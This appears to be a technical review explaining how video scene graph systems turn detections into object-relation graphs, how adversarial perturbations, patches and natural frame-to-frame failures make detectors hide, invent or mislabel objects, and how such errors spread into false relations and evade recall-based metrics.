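# Adversarial Perturbations and False Relations in Video Scene Graphs

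## How a video becomes a graph of objects and relations

A scene graph describes a scene using nodes for objects and directed edges for the relations between them. The graph of a kitchen might have the nodes "person", "cup" and "table", with a "holding" edge from the person to the cup. Computer vision researchers built these graphs first for still images and later for video, and use them to search for images, answer questions about pictures and recognise actions. Programs that do these tasks work from the graph, so an error in it can cause an error in their results.

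A spurious relation is an edge in the output graph that the scene does not support, such as "person, holding, knife" when nobody is holding a knife. Fog or glare can cause one, and so can a person who deliberately alters the image. Much of the direct evidence on both kinds of cause comes from still images, but a video system has additional parts that can fail.

### One clip, stage by stage

Take a clip a few seconds long, in which a person sits at a table, picks up a cup and drinks.

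In every frame, an object detector draws boxes around what it finds and gives each box a class label. Each labelled box is an entity, meaning an object as the system reports it, which may not correspond to anything in the room. *Spatial-Temporal Transformer for Dynamic Scene Graph Generation* (Cong, Liao and colleagues, 2021) describes a video model called STTran. For each entity, its detector outputs the box, a list of 2,048 numbers that encodes how the region looks, and a probability for every class. For the cup, that might be 0.9 for "cup", with the rest spread over "bottle", "phone" and others. Even on clean video, the detector's mean average precision, a standard detection score, was only 24.6 out of 100.

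A tracker then links the boxes that show the same object in successive frames. Each linked sequence is a track, and the clip should yield three, for the person, the cup and the table. Without tracks, the system has a cup on a table at one moment and a cup in a hand at another, but no record that they are the same cup.

Systems differ in when, or whether, they match objects across frames. *Synthetic Visual Genome 2* (Gao et al., 2026) tracks objects through the clip, then uses GPT-5 to infer their relations. The annotation pipeline in *Learning to Evolve Scenes* (2026) extracts relations frame by frame, then matches objects across frames and merges the frame graphs into one. The merged graph keeps every node and relation observed during the time span because any single frame may miss some of them, so a false edge from one frame also enters the graph of the whole span. STTran builds no tracks.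 Its attention layers combine information about relations from two neighbouring frames.

The next step is predicate classification. For each ordered pair of entities, a classifier chooses either a predicate, which is the label on an edge ("holding", "in front of"), or a special label that means "no relation". The subject, predicate and object together form a triplet, such as person, holding, cup. *Neural Motifs* (Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues, 2017) writes the whole sequence for a still image as a product of three probabilities, for boxes, entity labels and relations in that order.

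In STTran, the classifier receives one vector per pair of entities, containing the appearance of each entity, the appearance of the region covering both boxes, the positions of the boxes, and a 200-number code for each class label. All of this comes from the detector's output or internal features, so the classifier has no independent information about the scene. Each triplet's score is the product of the confidences for its two entities and their relation. With 0.95 for the person, 0.8 for "holding" and 0.9 for the cup, the score is about 0.68.

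This multiplication lowers the ranking of relations to objects detected with low confidence, but it does not help when a wrong detection has high confidence. Cong and colleagues show a frame of ordinary video, with no attacker involved, in which the detector found, with high confidence, a "medicine" and a "notebook" that were not in the annotation. Wrong relations appeared among the ten highest-ranked triplets.

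The last stage is event recognition. Over the clip, the graph should change from (person, not contacting, cup) to (person, holding, cup), and then to (person, drinking from, cup). *Action Genome* (Ji, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) notes that a change in contact often marks an action: "not contacting" followed by "holding" may mean that the person is picking something up. The paper's recogniser turns each frame's graph into a grid with one cell for every combination of 35 object classes and 25 predicates, 875 cells in all. The cell for "cup" and "holding" contains the confidence in the cup multiplied by the confidence in the relation. The recogniser combines the grids over time with ordinary video features and outputs action labels. The grid does not include boxes, so a false "holding" fills its cell just as a true one would, and only the video features can offset it. Recognition depends heavily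 on the quality of the graphs. On Charades, a collection of videos with action labels, mean average precision was 44.3% with predicted graphs and 60.3% with human-annotated ones.

Some systems have no separate stages. *A Comprehensive Survey of Scene Graphs* (Chang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes methods that detect objects and then relate them from methods that predict objects and relations jointly. Some recent vision-language models write out the whole graph as text. *SceneGraphVLM* (Makarov, Gizetdinov and Yudin, 2026) presents one such model, which can take the previous frame's graph as extra input. On the video benchmark PVSG, its score, an average of accuracy on objects and on relations, was 0.688 when it was given the correct previous graph and 0.365 when it had to use its own. Errors may well carry over from frame to frame even without an attacker, but the gap probably overstates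 this effect because a correct graph of one frame contains much of the answer for the next.

### Visual Genome and Action Genome

Most training and testing uses two datasets. *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) collected crud workers' annotations of 108,249 still images, with an average of 21 objects and 18 relations per image. Each relation runs from a subject to an object, so a dog chasing a man is distinct from a man chasing a dog. The workers used their own words, and *Haystack* (Lorenz, Barthel and colleagues, 2023) counts 33,877 object classes and 40,480 predicate classes in the result. Most researchers therefore use a reduced version with 150 object classes and 50 predicates.

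Action Genome is the video counterpart of image scene graph datasets. Ji and colleagues built it on Charades, a set of roughly 10,000 clips averaging 30 seconds each. It covers 234,253 frames, with 476,229 boxes around objects of 35 classes, not counting people, and 1,715,568 relations. Every relation connects a person and an object. Of the 25 predicates, three describe attention ("looking at", "not looking at", "unsure"), six describe position, such as "in front of" and "beneath", and sixteen describe contact, such as "holding" and "writing on".

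Neither dataset labels everything that is true in the picture. An image with 21 objects has 420 ordered pairs, but Visual Genome labels only about 18 relations. The gaps in Action Genome are partly deliberate, since annotators labelled five frames per action and only the objects involved in it. If two cups stand on the table and the person drinks from one, the other gets no box. A system that correctly reports the second cup as "in front of" the person then produces an edge that the annotation lacks.

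### Three settings for finding the fault

Researchers test the same model in three settings, which differ in how much information they give it. In predicate classification (PredCls), they supply the correct boxes and labels, and the model predicts only the predicates. In scene graph classification (SGCls), they supply the boxes, and the model predicts the labels and predicates. In scene graph detection (SGDet), the model gets only the image.

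Suppose glare falls on the clip and the triplet (person, holding, cup) disappears from the graph. If the triplet is missing even in PredCls, which is given the cup's correct box and label, the problem is in the predicate classifier or the image features that reach it. If the triplet appears in PredCls but not in SGCls, a wrong label is the likely cause. If it is missing only in SGDet, the detector probably failed to put a proper box around the cup.

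In PredCls, the boxes and labels are clean, but the appearance features still come from the perturbed pixels. A perturbation can therefore change the predicted predicate even when the objects are correct. This makes PredCls useful for studying false relations, because it isolates the perturbation's direct effect on the predicate. SGCls and SGDet mix that effect with errors in the objects.

On clean video STTran finds 71.8% of annotated triplets among its twenty highest-ranked predictions in PredCls, 47.5% in SGCls and 34.1% in SGDet. It is tempting to read off that labels cost 24 points and boxes another 13. Yet such figures depend heavily on the rules of scoring. RelDN, a model designed for still images, went through Action Genome twice, once with the team that made the dataset and once with the team behind STTran:

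| Setting | Supplied to the model | RelDN, 2019 test | RelDN, 2021 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredCls | boxes and labels | 49.4% | 69.5% |
| SGCls | boxes | 46.7% | 45.4% |
| SGDet | image only | 35.6% | 32.8% |

In the 2019 test, scores fall by under 3 points from PredCls to SGCls, and Ji and colleagues concluded that poor detection was holding the models back. In the 2021 test, they fall by 24 points, and wrong labels seem to be the bigger problem. Cong and colleagues attribute the jump in PredCls scores to an output rule that allowed each person-object pair one attention relation and one contact relation, where the earlier test allowed only one or the other. The two teams also trained different detectors. Comparing settings can therefore locate a fault within one study, but gaps from different studies are not comparable.

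### What recall counts

The percentages above are values of recall at K, or R@K. Lorenz, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *A Review and Efficient Implementation of Scene Graph Generation Metrics*, give the formal definition. Let G be the set of annotated triplets for an image and X_K the K triplets that the model ranks highest. Then

R@K = |G ∩ X_K| / |G|,

averaged over all images. A predicted entity counts as the annotated one if the labels agree and the boxes overlap enough. The usual threshold is 0.5 for the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

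Consider the frame in which the person has just lifted the cup, and suppose it carries four annotated triplets:

- person, looking at, cup
- person, holding, cup
- cup, in front of, person
- table, in front of, person

A model that ranks all of the four relations in its top 20 except "holding" has an R@20 of 3/4, or 75%, and so does a model that misses only the relation with the table. Mean recall, mR@K, gives the two models different scores because it computes recall for each predicate and then averages over the predicates. The model without "holding" scores 100% on "looking at", 0% on "holding" and 100% on "in front of", which averages to 67%. The model without the table scores 100%, 100% and 50%, which averages to 83%. Mean recall is needed because a few generic predicates dominate the data. In PSG, a still-image dataset, "on", "beside" and "over" make up 52% of all labels, and Lorenz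 and colleagues calculate that a model which got only those three right would reach a recall of 0.42.

Suppose a model finds all four annotated triplets and adds a fifth, (person, touching, table), while both of the person's hands are in the air. All five are in the top 20. The four annotated triplets are still found, so R@20 is 4/4, or 100%. Mean recall is also 100%, because it averages only over the relations in this frame's annotation, which do not include "touching". The scores also stay the same if the model adds (person, holding, phone) when there is no phone. The invented phone matches no annotated object, so the standard procedure discards the triplet before computing the score.

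A false edge lowers recall only when it displaces a true one, either by pushing a true triplet below rank K or by taking the only slot for a pair that is allowed one predicate. Action Genome has on average about seven annotated relations per frame, so at K = 20 about thirteen places can hold false triplets without lowering recall. When Cong and colleagues ran PredCls with many predicates allowed per pair and K = 50, all seven methods they compared scored between 99.0% and 99.6%, results they themselves call unconvincing. One of the seven reaches only 54.7% when each pair is allowed one predicate.

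The field has a decent reason for using recall. *Scene Graph Generation from Objects, Phrases and Region Captions* (2017) chose it over average precision because the annotation is incomplete, and a measure that penalised unmatched edges would also penalise true relations that nobody had labelled. But this makes recall alone a poor measure for studying spurious relations, since it doesn't penalise them either. Makarov and colleagues computed both recall and precision, the share of predicted relations that match the annotation, on the still images of PSG. Their own model had a recall of 0.217 and a precision of 0.338, while a rival model, R1-SGG, had a recall of 0.364 and a precision of 0.105. R1-SGG therefore ranks higher by recall, even though roughly nine in ten of its predicted relations matched nothing in the annotation.

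The annotation is not enough to determine how many of those unmatched edges are false. That requires labels for relations that do not hold. *Haystack* provides some, because its annotators marked more than 25,000 proposed relations on still images as right or wrong. Action Genome has a similar label, "not contacting", for one kind of relation. Without such labels, a study of attacks has to define its own measures, or report recall and leave the added edges uncounted.

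### Changes to the input, and who can make them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input computed to make a model err. The best-known form is small and covers the whole frame. The attacker adds a value to every pixel, keeps each addition under a fixed limit (8 steps on a scale of 255 is a common choice), and searches within that limit for the pattern that most raises the score of a wrong answer or lowers the score of a right one. The person and the cup look unchanged to a viewer. A patch changes only one small region, but by as much as the attacker likes, so it is often plainly visible, for example as a garish square on the table or on a shirt.

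A corruption is a degradation not aimed at any model, such as sensor noise, fog or glare. *Towards Unbiased and Robust Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Generation and Anticipation* (Peddi, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) applies corruptions to video at test time to imitate the conditions a system would meet in use. This tests how well a model performs in bad conditions, but not how well it withstands an opponent who tries thousands of patterns and keeps the most damaging. A model that does well on fog can still fail completely on a computed perturbation.

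A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training, either by altering part of the training data or by training the model and passing it on. The model works normally until a chosen trigger, such as a small sticker, appears in the input. Tests on clean video will not reveal the backdoor because the video does not contain the trigger.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In the white-box case, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how to change each pixel to raise the score of "person, holding, knife", then repeat the calculation step by step. An attacker who sees only the outputs has to send many altered frames and work from how the outputs change, which is slower, and even slower if the system returns a finished graph without confidence scores. An attacker with no access at all can compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it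 also works on the target. "Black-box" covers both of these weaker positions, so a claim that an attack works in a black-box setting doesn't make clear whether the attacker could see the target's outputs.

What the attacker controls matters just as much, particularly on video. An attacker who can change the pixels has access to the stream between camera and model, and can give every frame its own perturbation. One who can only place an object in the scene has a single fixed pattern, which must keep working while the cup turns, the light changes and a hand covers half of it. An attacker who controls the training doesn't need access to the camera stream later, only a way to get the trigger into view.

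## Making a detector miss, invent or mislabel an object

An attacker can create a false relation in the graph by attacking only the object detector, because a wrong entity can lead to wrong edges. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied a family of attacks called targeted objectness gradient (TOG), which let the attacker choose whether to hide objects, invent them or change their labels. The main experiments used still images and gave the attacker access to the model's weights.

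### From pixels to a wrong object

A detector considers many candidate boxes at once. It gives each box a position, class probabilities and an objectness score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. It then discards boxes with low confidence, and where several of the remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest confidence.

Training compares this output with the annotation. The error, or loss, has one term for each kind of score:

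L = L_obj + L_bbox + L_class

Training changes the model's weights to make L smaller. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels instead. In general form, one step of TOG is

x′(t+1) = Π[ x′(t) − α · sign(∇L*(x′(t), O*)) ]

Here x′(t) is the image after t steps, and O* is the list of detections that the attacker wants. The loss L* measures how far the detector's output is from that list. Its gradient, ∇L*, gives the direction in which changing each pixel's value would increase the loss. The attack changes each value by a small amount α in the opposite direction. If a value is then more than ε from the original, the projection Π brings it back to that limit. Chow and colleagues set ε to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel with the value 120 can end up between 112 and 128. They ran the attack for ten steps.

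To hide objects, the attacker sets O* to an empty list and uses only the objectness loss. Repeated steps lower the objectness scores until no candidate passes the threshold. The cup's most probable class may still be "cup", but the detector does not output the object.

The attacker invents objects by reversing the sign of the same loss. Each step then moves the output away from the empty list, and patches of bare wall or table pass the threshold as objects.

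To make a detector mislabel objects, the attacker takes its output on the clean image, keeps the boxes and changes the labels, for example from "cup" to "phone". This edited output becomes the target of the attack. The detector's boxes and objectness scores already match the target, so nearly all the loss comes from the class term.

Some detectors have no separate objectness score. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* that attackers hide an object from these detectors by lowering the class confidence, or invent one by raising it.

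An attacker can also target only the position of the box. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) tried this in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, using a similar step-by-step attack and the same pixel limit. The attack reduced a standard detector's average precision from 80.4 to 0.2 out of 100. A box that has moved off the cup counts as two errors, because the cup no longer has a box and the displaced box surrounds something else.

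Chow and colleagues tested TOG on two types of detector. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then labels them, while YOLOv3 and SSD512 locate and label objects in one pass. The test images came from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object classes, and MS COCO, which has 80. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) in per cent. For the mislabelling attack, the target label was the wrong class with either the highest or the lowest probability in the detector's original predictions.

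| Detector and test set | No attack | Hide | Invent | Mislabel, likeliest wrong class | Mislabel, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, VOC | 83.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.37 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 54.16 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

Unlike the recall scores used for scene graphs, mAP falls when a model adds false detections, so all of these errors push it towards zero. A score near zero could therefore come from any of them, but the number of detections distinguishes them. It dropped sharply under the hiding attack, rose sharply under the inventing attack and hardly changed under mislabelling.

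Removing the right label was also easier than imposing a particular wrong one. When the attack aimed for the least likely class, almost every object lost its correct label, but fewer than 80% received the chosen one. For an attacker who wants the graph to contain (person, holding, knife), making the detector label the cup as a bottle would not be enough.

The attack took about 0.4 to 1.7 seconds per image on a graphics card of the time. Video at 25 frames per second leaves 0.04 seconds per frame, so an attacker could perturb a recorded clip this way but could not keep up with a live stream. TOG also has a universal version for hiding and inventing objects, in which the attacker computes one pattern in advance from a set of training images and adds it to each incoming frame.

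### An early attack on video

Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, attacked detectors on video, where speed was already a problem. The leading method, DAG, optimised each image separately and took 9.3 seconds per image. Wei and colleagues instead trained a generator, a network that turns a clean frame into a perturbed one, which took 0.01 seconds per still image.

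They trained the generator against Faster R-CNN, mainly to push each proposed region towards a wrong class and to scramble the detector's internal features wherever there was an object. Scrambling the features made the attack also work on SSD300, a smaller relative of SSD512 that extracts features with the same type of network as Faster R-CNN. On still images, the generator reduced SSD300's mAP from 0.68 to 0.20, while DAG reduced it only to 0.64.

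For video they used ImageNet VID, with 138 test clips and 30 object classes. They perturbed the frames and ran each detector on every frame separately. Faster R-CNN fell from 0.43 to 0.03 and SSD300 from 0.50 to 0.06.

Many video detectors process only some frames and carry the boxes over to the rest. Wei and colleagues argued that these detectors would fail too because they rely on an image detector, but did not test any. The argument seems sound if the attacker can perturb every frame, but less certain if some frames stay clean. A frame-by-frame score also does not show how long each object stayed missing, which would affect a tracker.

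The perturbations may have been more noticeable than Wei and colleagues suggest when they describe their images as almost identical to the originals. Chow and colleagues ran the same attack on still images and measured pixel changes of up to 0.343, eleven times the limit they set for TOG.

### Without the model's weights

The near-zero scores depend on knowing the target detector. When Chow and colleagues computed a perturbation on Faster R-CNN and applied it to SSD300, SSD300's mAP only fell from 76.1 to 75.8, although both detectors use the same type of feature network. Other pairs were more vulnerable, and a perturbation computed on SSD512 lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 67.4 to 36.0. Even when a perturbation transfers, the target may make a different error from the one the attacker planned. In one example, a mislabelling attack computed on SSD300 caused SSD512 to report extra objects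 instead.

Nguyen and colleagues later re-tested several attacks under common rules, with ten steps and a slightly looser limit of 10 out of 255. Their version of TOG was far weaker than the original, even with full access to the model. On COCO images, YOLOv3 fell from 52.8 to 21.7 under an untargeted attack, to 32.1 when the attack hid objects and to 38.3 when it invented them. In the original test, with a tighter limit, the same type of detector had fallen to 3.5 or below in these three cases. Nguyen and colleagues had to rewrite TOG for different software, and they warn that their results may differ from the original ones. Li and colleagues' experiments support the lower figures from the original test. With twenty steps and a limit of 8, their attack on the class scores reduced Faster R-CNN from 80.4 to 0.1. An undefended detector probably has very little resistance to a well-tuned attack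 by someone who has its weights.

For attackers without the weights, the survey's most useful experiment used EBAD, an attack that computes one perturbation on several known detectors at once. Nguyen and colleagues computed perturbations on four older detectors and applied them to a wide range of models. They also added random noise of the same strength, to see how much damage an untargeted change would do:

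| Detector | mAP lost to the attack | mAP lost to random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 network | 23.3% | 5.3% |
| DETR, which uses a transformer | 25.5% | 5.5% |
| Grounding DINO (two versions), trained on images and text | 6.1% and 9.1% | 2.5% and 2.9% |

These are shares of each detector's clean score. The more recent models clearly did better, and for Grounding DINO the computed pattern did only two to three times as much damage as noise. But these perturbations were computed on other models. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) attacks transformer detectors directly by collapsing the attention map, which determines which image regions the model relates to each other, and detection then collapses too. The paper also confirms that perturbations computed on older convolutional detectors transfer poorly to the DETR family. A transformer detector may therefore look robust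 only because nobody has computed an attack on it.

Small objects were the most vulnerable. In the four-detector test, one version of Grounding DINO lost 16.9% of its score on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 8.0% on large ones. In ordinary footage, handheld cups and phones are often that small, so the objects that define many actions may be among the easiest to attack.

### Printed patches

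To make a patch keep working despite printing, changing light and a moving camera, attackers commonly simulate many of these changes during optimisation and minimise the average loss across them. Some methods also penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce and large differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera would blur.

Much of the recent work is on hiding pedestrians from detectors. In Action Genome, where every relation involves a person, hiding a person would remove all of that person's edges from the graph. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that a patch trained on YOLOv9 reduced that detector's mAP to 6.95% on INRIA, a set of still images of pedestrians. The paper also includes a physical demonstration.

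Success again depends on guessing the right kind of model. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a patch trained on YOLOv5 succeeded 87% of the time against YOLOv2, a related model. Patches trained on YOLO models succeeded only 4 to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN, and 16 to 62% against Deformable DETR, a transformer. Patches trained on Deformable DETR succeeded about 74% of the time against YOLO. Based on these figures, an attacker who has to guess might do better to train on the transformer.

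Patches can change labels too. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the detector's output scores. With a patch added to the digital image, the detector labelled a boat (confidence 0.91 before the attack) as a cat (0.92). With a printed patch, it labelled a bicycle (0.95 before the attack) as a motorbike, but with a confidence of only 0.36. A system that keeps only detections above 0.7, the default for Faster R-CNN in Chow and colleagues' tests, would discard the motorbike, so the patch would hide the bicycle instead of renaming it.

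Ordinary image noise can lower a detector's accuracy further. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), applying patches to COCO images lowered YOLOv11's mAP from 45.7 to 41.5, and adding natural noise to the patch lowered it to 25.5. Without a figure for noise alone, it is hard to say how much the patch contributed to the combined drop.

Results from different patch studies are also difficult to compare. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier physical attacks as sensitive to their surroundings and poor at transferring between models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the field needs a common benchmark for physical attacks. A high success rate in one paper may therefore depend heavily on the viewing angles and lighting used.

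### Failures between nearly identical frames

Detectors also fail without an attacker. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues measured how much a detector's output changes between video frames that look the same to people. They took one frame from each of 1,109 clips, plus up to ten frames before it and ten after (about 0.3 seconds either way). Human reviewers removed neighbouring frames with significant movement, blur or background change.

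The researchers then scored each detector twice, once on the original frames and once on the neighbouring frame from each clip where it did worst:

| Detector | Original frame | Worst similar frame | Drop | Drop when labels are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 | 12.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 63.1 | 50.6 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 79.4 | 63.7 | 15.7 | 10.6 |

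The last column measures only whether the box was in the right place. On this measure, the drop is almost as large for the two Faster R-CNN models, so they were misplacing boxes as well as choosing wrong labels. In one clip, the detector labelled a fox correctly in one frame and as a sheep in a nearby frame.

These figures describe the worst of about twenty frames, so they do not mean that a typical neighbouring frame lowers the score by 14 points. An earlier study of image classifiers, cited by Shankar and colleagues, found a loss of only about 3% for frames up to 0.3 seconds away. The worst frame can still matter a great deal to a scene graph, because a pipeline that merges frame graphs and keeps every node, like the one in *Learning to Evolve Scenes*, would keep the sheep for the whole time span.

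All three detectors are old, and a current one may well do better, but engineers still work around the problem. *Albireo* (2026), a framework for running video detectors on small devices, describes how a shadow, blur or partial occlusion can push an object below the confidence threshold for a single frame. If the system deletes the object immediately and then requires several detections before accepting it again, one bad frame can become a gap of several frames. *Albireo* therefore keeps an object it recently detected with confidence in the output for up to two missed detections. In pilot tests, extending this to five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed in the output, so a method for recovering missed objects can also produce false ones.

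*PTC-IoU* (2026) offers a way to measure flicker without annotation. It pairs boxes of the same class that overlap by at least 0.5 in two successive frames, and computes

Det_t = C_t / (S_{t−1} + S_t − C_t)

S_t is the total confidence of all detections in frame t, and C_t is the confidence that the paired boxes share. If the detector finds the person with a confidence of 0.95 in both frames, but finds the cup with 0.90 only in the first, the score is 0.95 / (1.85 + 0.95 − 0.95), or about 0.51, compared with 1 for two identical frames. The score measures whether detections are stable, not whether they are correct, so a perturbation that produced the same false phone in every frame would still score 1.

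### Training on attacked images

The main defence at the level of the detector is adversarial training, which *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) carried over from image classifiers. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model and teaches it to give the correct answer anyway:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging perturbation δ within the limit ε, and the outer minimum is the choice of model weights θ that minimizes the average worst-case damage.

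Li and colleagues re-tested several versions of this defence on PASCAL VOC, with the limit at 8 out of 255 and twenty attack steps. The results for Faster R-CNN, in average precision, were:

| Training | Clean images | Attack on class scores | Attack on box positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial, with a robust feature network | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

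Plain adversarial training lowered scores on clean images by 22 points. Li and colleagues recovered half of that loss, and also improved scores under attack, by starting from a feature network already trained adversarially on a large image collection. Even so, the best of these models dropped from 69.7 to 32.2 when the attack targeted its class scores. Box positions were less affected, so wrong labels are likely to remain a problem even for a defended detector.

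The loss in clean accuracy affects every frame, even when no one is attacking. The survey *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024) describes the same trade-off and adds that adversarial training is often much slower than ordinary training. Li and colleagues avoided most of the extra time by reusing calculations between steps. To defend against patches, *IPG* (2025) trained on equal amounts of clean and attacked data, but still found somewhat lower accuracy on clean COCO images.

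RobustDet, which Li and colleagues call AARD, seemed to escape the trade-off. It uses a separate component to identify adversarial images and adjusts the detector accordingly. On the older detector SSD, it scored 75.4 points on clean images, against 76.2 for ordinary training, and its developers reported 41.5 under an attack on the class scores. When Li and colleagues ran the same type of attack with smaller steps on the released model, the score was 0.7. The component detected only large perturbations, so a series of small updates got past it. Reported robustness is therefore weak evidence until the defence has been tested against an attack adapted to it. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still describes RobustDet as more accurate than adversarial training on both clean and attacked images.

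Adversarial training also does little to reduce the natural failures. Shankar and colleagues included an adversarially trained image classifier in their tests on YouTube clips. Its accuracy fell by 10.4 points between the original and the worst similar frame, compared with 13.2 for an ordinary classifier. But it started from a lower score, and the two had nearly the same accuracy on the worst frames, at 43.2% and 43.8%.

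## How a wrong object label produces a wrong relation

If a detector labels the cup as a phone, the predicate classifier usually receives "phone" as part of its input. How much this changes the relation depends on how heavily the classifier relies on labels. Neural Motifs, the still-image model by Zellers and colleagues, relies on them a great deal, and researchers were still building on it in 2025. Written out for a graph G and an image I, its product of three probabilities is

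P(G | I) = P(B | I) · P(O | B, I) · P(R | B, O, I)

B stands for the boxes, O for the object labels and R for the relations. In the last factor, the model predicts relations using its own predicted labels. If O includes the label "phone", the model predicts relations as it would for a scene with a phone in it.

The problem depends on how the model computes the last factor, and in particular on how much weight it gives to O. The formula alone doesn't cause the problem, since it holds for any joint probability of boxes, labels and relations and assumes nothing about the scene.

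### What two labels reveal about a relation

The label prior is how often each predicate occurs between two given object classes in the training data. Zellers and colleagues measured how well it predicts relations in Visual Genome without using the image. Given the labels of both objects, the most common predicate was right 70% of the time, and the five most common included the right one 97% of the time. Knowing the predicate, however, revealed little about the objects.

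The Neural Motifs paper turned the label prior into a baseline that looks up the most common predicate for each pair of labels. With correct boxes and labels (PredCls), the baseline reached an R@100 of 64.1%, compared with 67.1% for the full Neural Motifs model. The gap was wider at R@20 (49.4% against 58.5%), which suggests that the image helped the model more with ranking relations than with choosing predicates. When both had to detect the objects themselves, a version of the baseline that also required the two boxes to overlap reached an R@100 of 30.1%, and the full model reached 30.3%.

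The 70% figure probably overstates how predictable actions are. About half the relations in Visual Genome are geometric, such as "above", and 41% are possessive, such as "wearing". Only 8.7% describe activities, such as "carrying" or "eating". The labels "man" and "shirt" leave little doubt about the relation, but a man and a cup could be related in several ways.

### Inside the edge classifier

Neural Motifs starts with class probabilities for each box. A recurrent network, which processes the boxes one after another, combines these with the image features and with what it has computed for the other boxes. It then picks the highest-scoring label and discards the rest. Later steps therefore receive the same label for a cup misclassified as a phone by a narrow margin as for an unmistakable phone.

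For each ordered pair of objects i and j, the model then computes

g_ij = (W_h d_i) ∘ (W_t d_j) ∘ f_ij

P(predicate | B, O) = softmax(W_r g_ij + w(o_i, o_j))

Here d_i and d_j describe the two objects in context, including their chosen labels, and f_ij describes the image region that covers both boxes. The W terms are learned weights, ∘ multiplies two lists number by number, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The last term, w(o_i, o_j), is a bias that the model looks up from the two labels. It is a list with one number for each predicate, including "no relation". With 150 classes, there are 22,500 pairs of labels, each with its own list.

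A changed label therefore replaces the whole list of relation biases, even if the image features stay the same. Suppose the image features score "drinking from" 2 points above "holding", which softmax turns into odds of about 7 to 1. If the bias for a person and a phone adds 4 points more to "holding" than to "drinking from", "holding" leads by 2 and the odds reverse. "Drinking from" would still win if the image features put it more than 4 points ahead.

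Training encourages this reliance on labels. Zellers and colleagues first trained the model to predict predicates from correct object labels, so this stage did not train it to handle wrong ones. They later fine-tuned it on boxes from the detector, mainly because models that use context did worse when switched abruptly to imperfect boxes.

### A flipped label in numbers

The following example uses invented numbers. On the clean frame, a detector gives the object in the person's hand a probability of 0.55 for "cup" and 0.40 for "phone". A perturbation lowers "cup" to 0.42 and raises "phone" to 0.53. In the training data, the predicate is "drinking from" for 50% of person-cup pairs and 1% of person-phone pairs.

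A model can commit to the top label, as Neural Motifs does, or it can average over the possible labels. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Representation Learning for Enhanced 3D Semantic Scene Graph Prediction*, write the average as

P(e | z_i, z_j) = Σ P(e | o_i, o_j) · P(o_i | z_i) · P(o_j | z_j)

where e is the predicate, z_i and z_j are the features of the two objects, and the sum runs over all possible pairs of labels. If the person's label is certain and only "cup" and "phone" count, the clean frame gives 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.279.

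| | Clean frame | Perturbed frame |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cup" | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Probability of "phone" | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| "Drinking from", committing to the top label | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| "Drinking from", averaging over both labels | 0.279 | 0.215 |

The perturbation shifted only 0.13 of probability, but it cut the committed model's estimate by a factor of fifty, while the averaging model's estimate fell by less than a quarter. The committed model now gives most of the probability to other predicates, such as "holding", and the graph may contain (person, holding, phone).

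Averaging helps only when the two labels have similar scores. If a stronger attack pushes "cup" down to 0.05 and "phone" up to 0.93, the average falls to about 0.034. Averaging also doesn't correct the node's label. If the averaging model still ranks "drinking from" first, it outputs (person, drinking from, phone), which is false because there is no phone. A wrong label makes the triplet wrong whether or not the predicate changes. If the detector had mistaken the cup for a bottle, the predicate would probably have stayed the same, since people also drink from bottles, but the triplet would still have been wrong.

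### How many edges one object can reach

A graph with n objects has n(n − 1) directed pairs. Each object is the subject in n − 1 of them and the object in another n − 1, so one wrong label changes the input for 2(n − 1) pairs. With ten objects, one wrong label affects 18 of the 90 pairs, two affect 34, and three affect 48. An invented object adds 2n pairs, or 20 in this case, and a hidden one removes 18.

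Most pairs of objects have no relation, so the number of true relations at risk is much smaller than the number of pairs. An average Visual Genome image has 21 objects and 18 relations, so each object takes part in about 1.7 relations on average, though central objects have more. In one of Zellers and colleagues' examples, the detector missed a house, and the model missed five relations as a result.

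Action Genome has only person-object relations, so a wrong label on the cup affects only the cup's relations with people. But a person and an object often have several relations at once. The dataset has about 3.6 relations per annotated object, and all of an object's relations become false triplets if its label is wrong.

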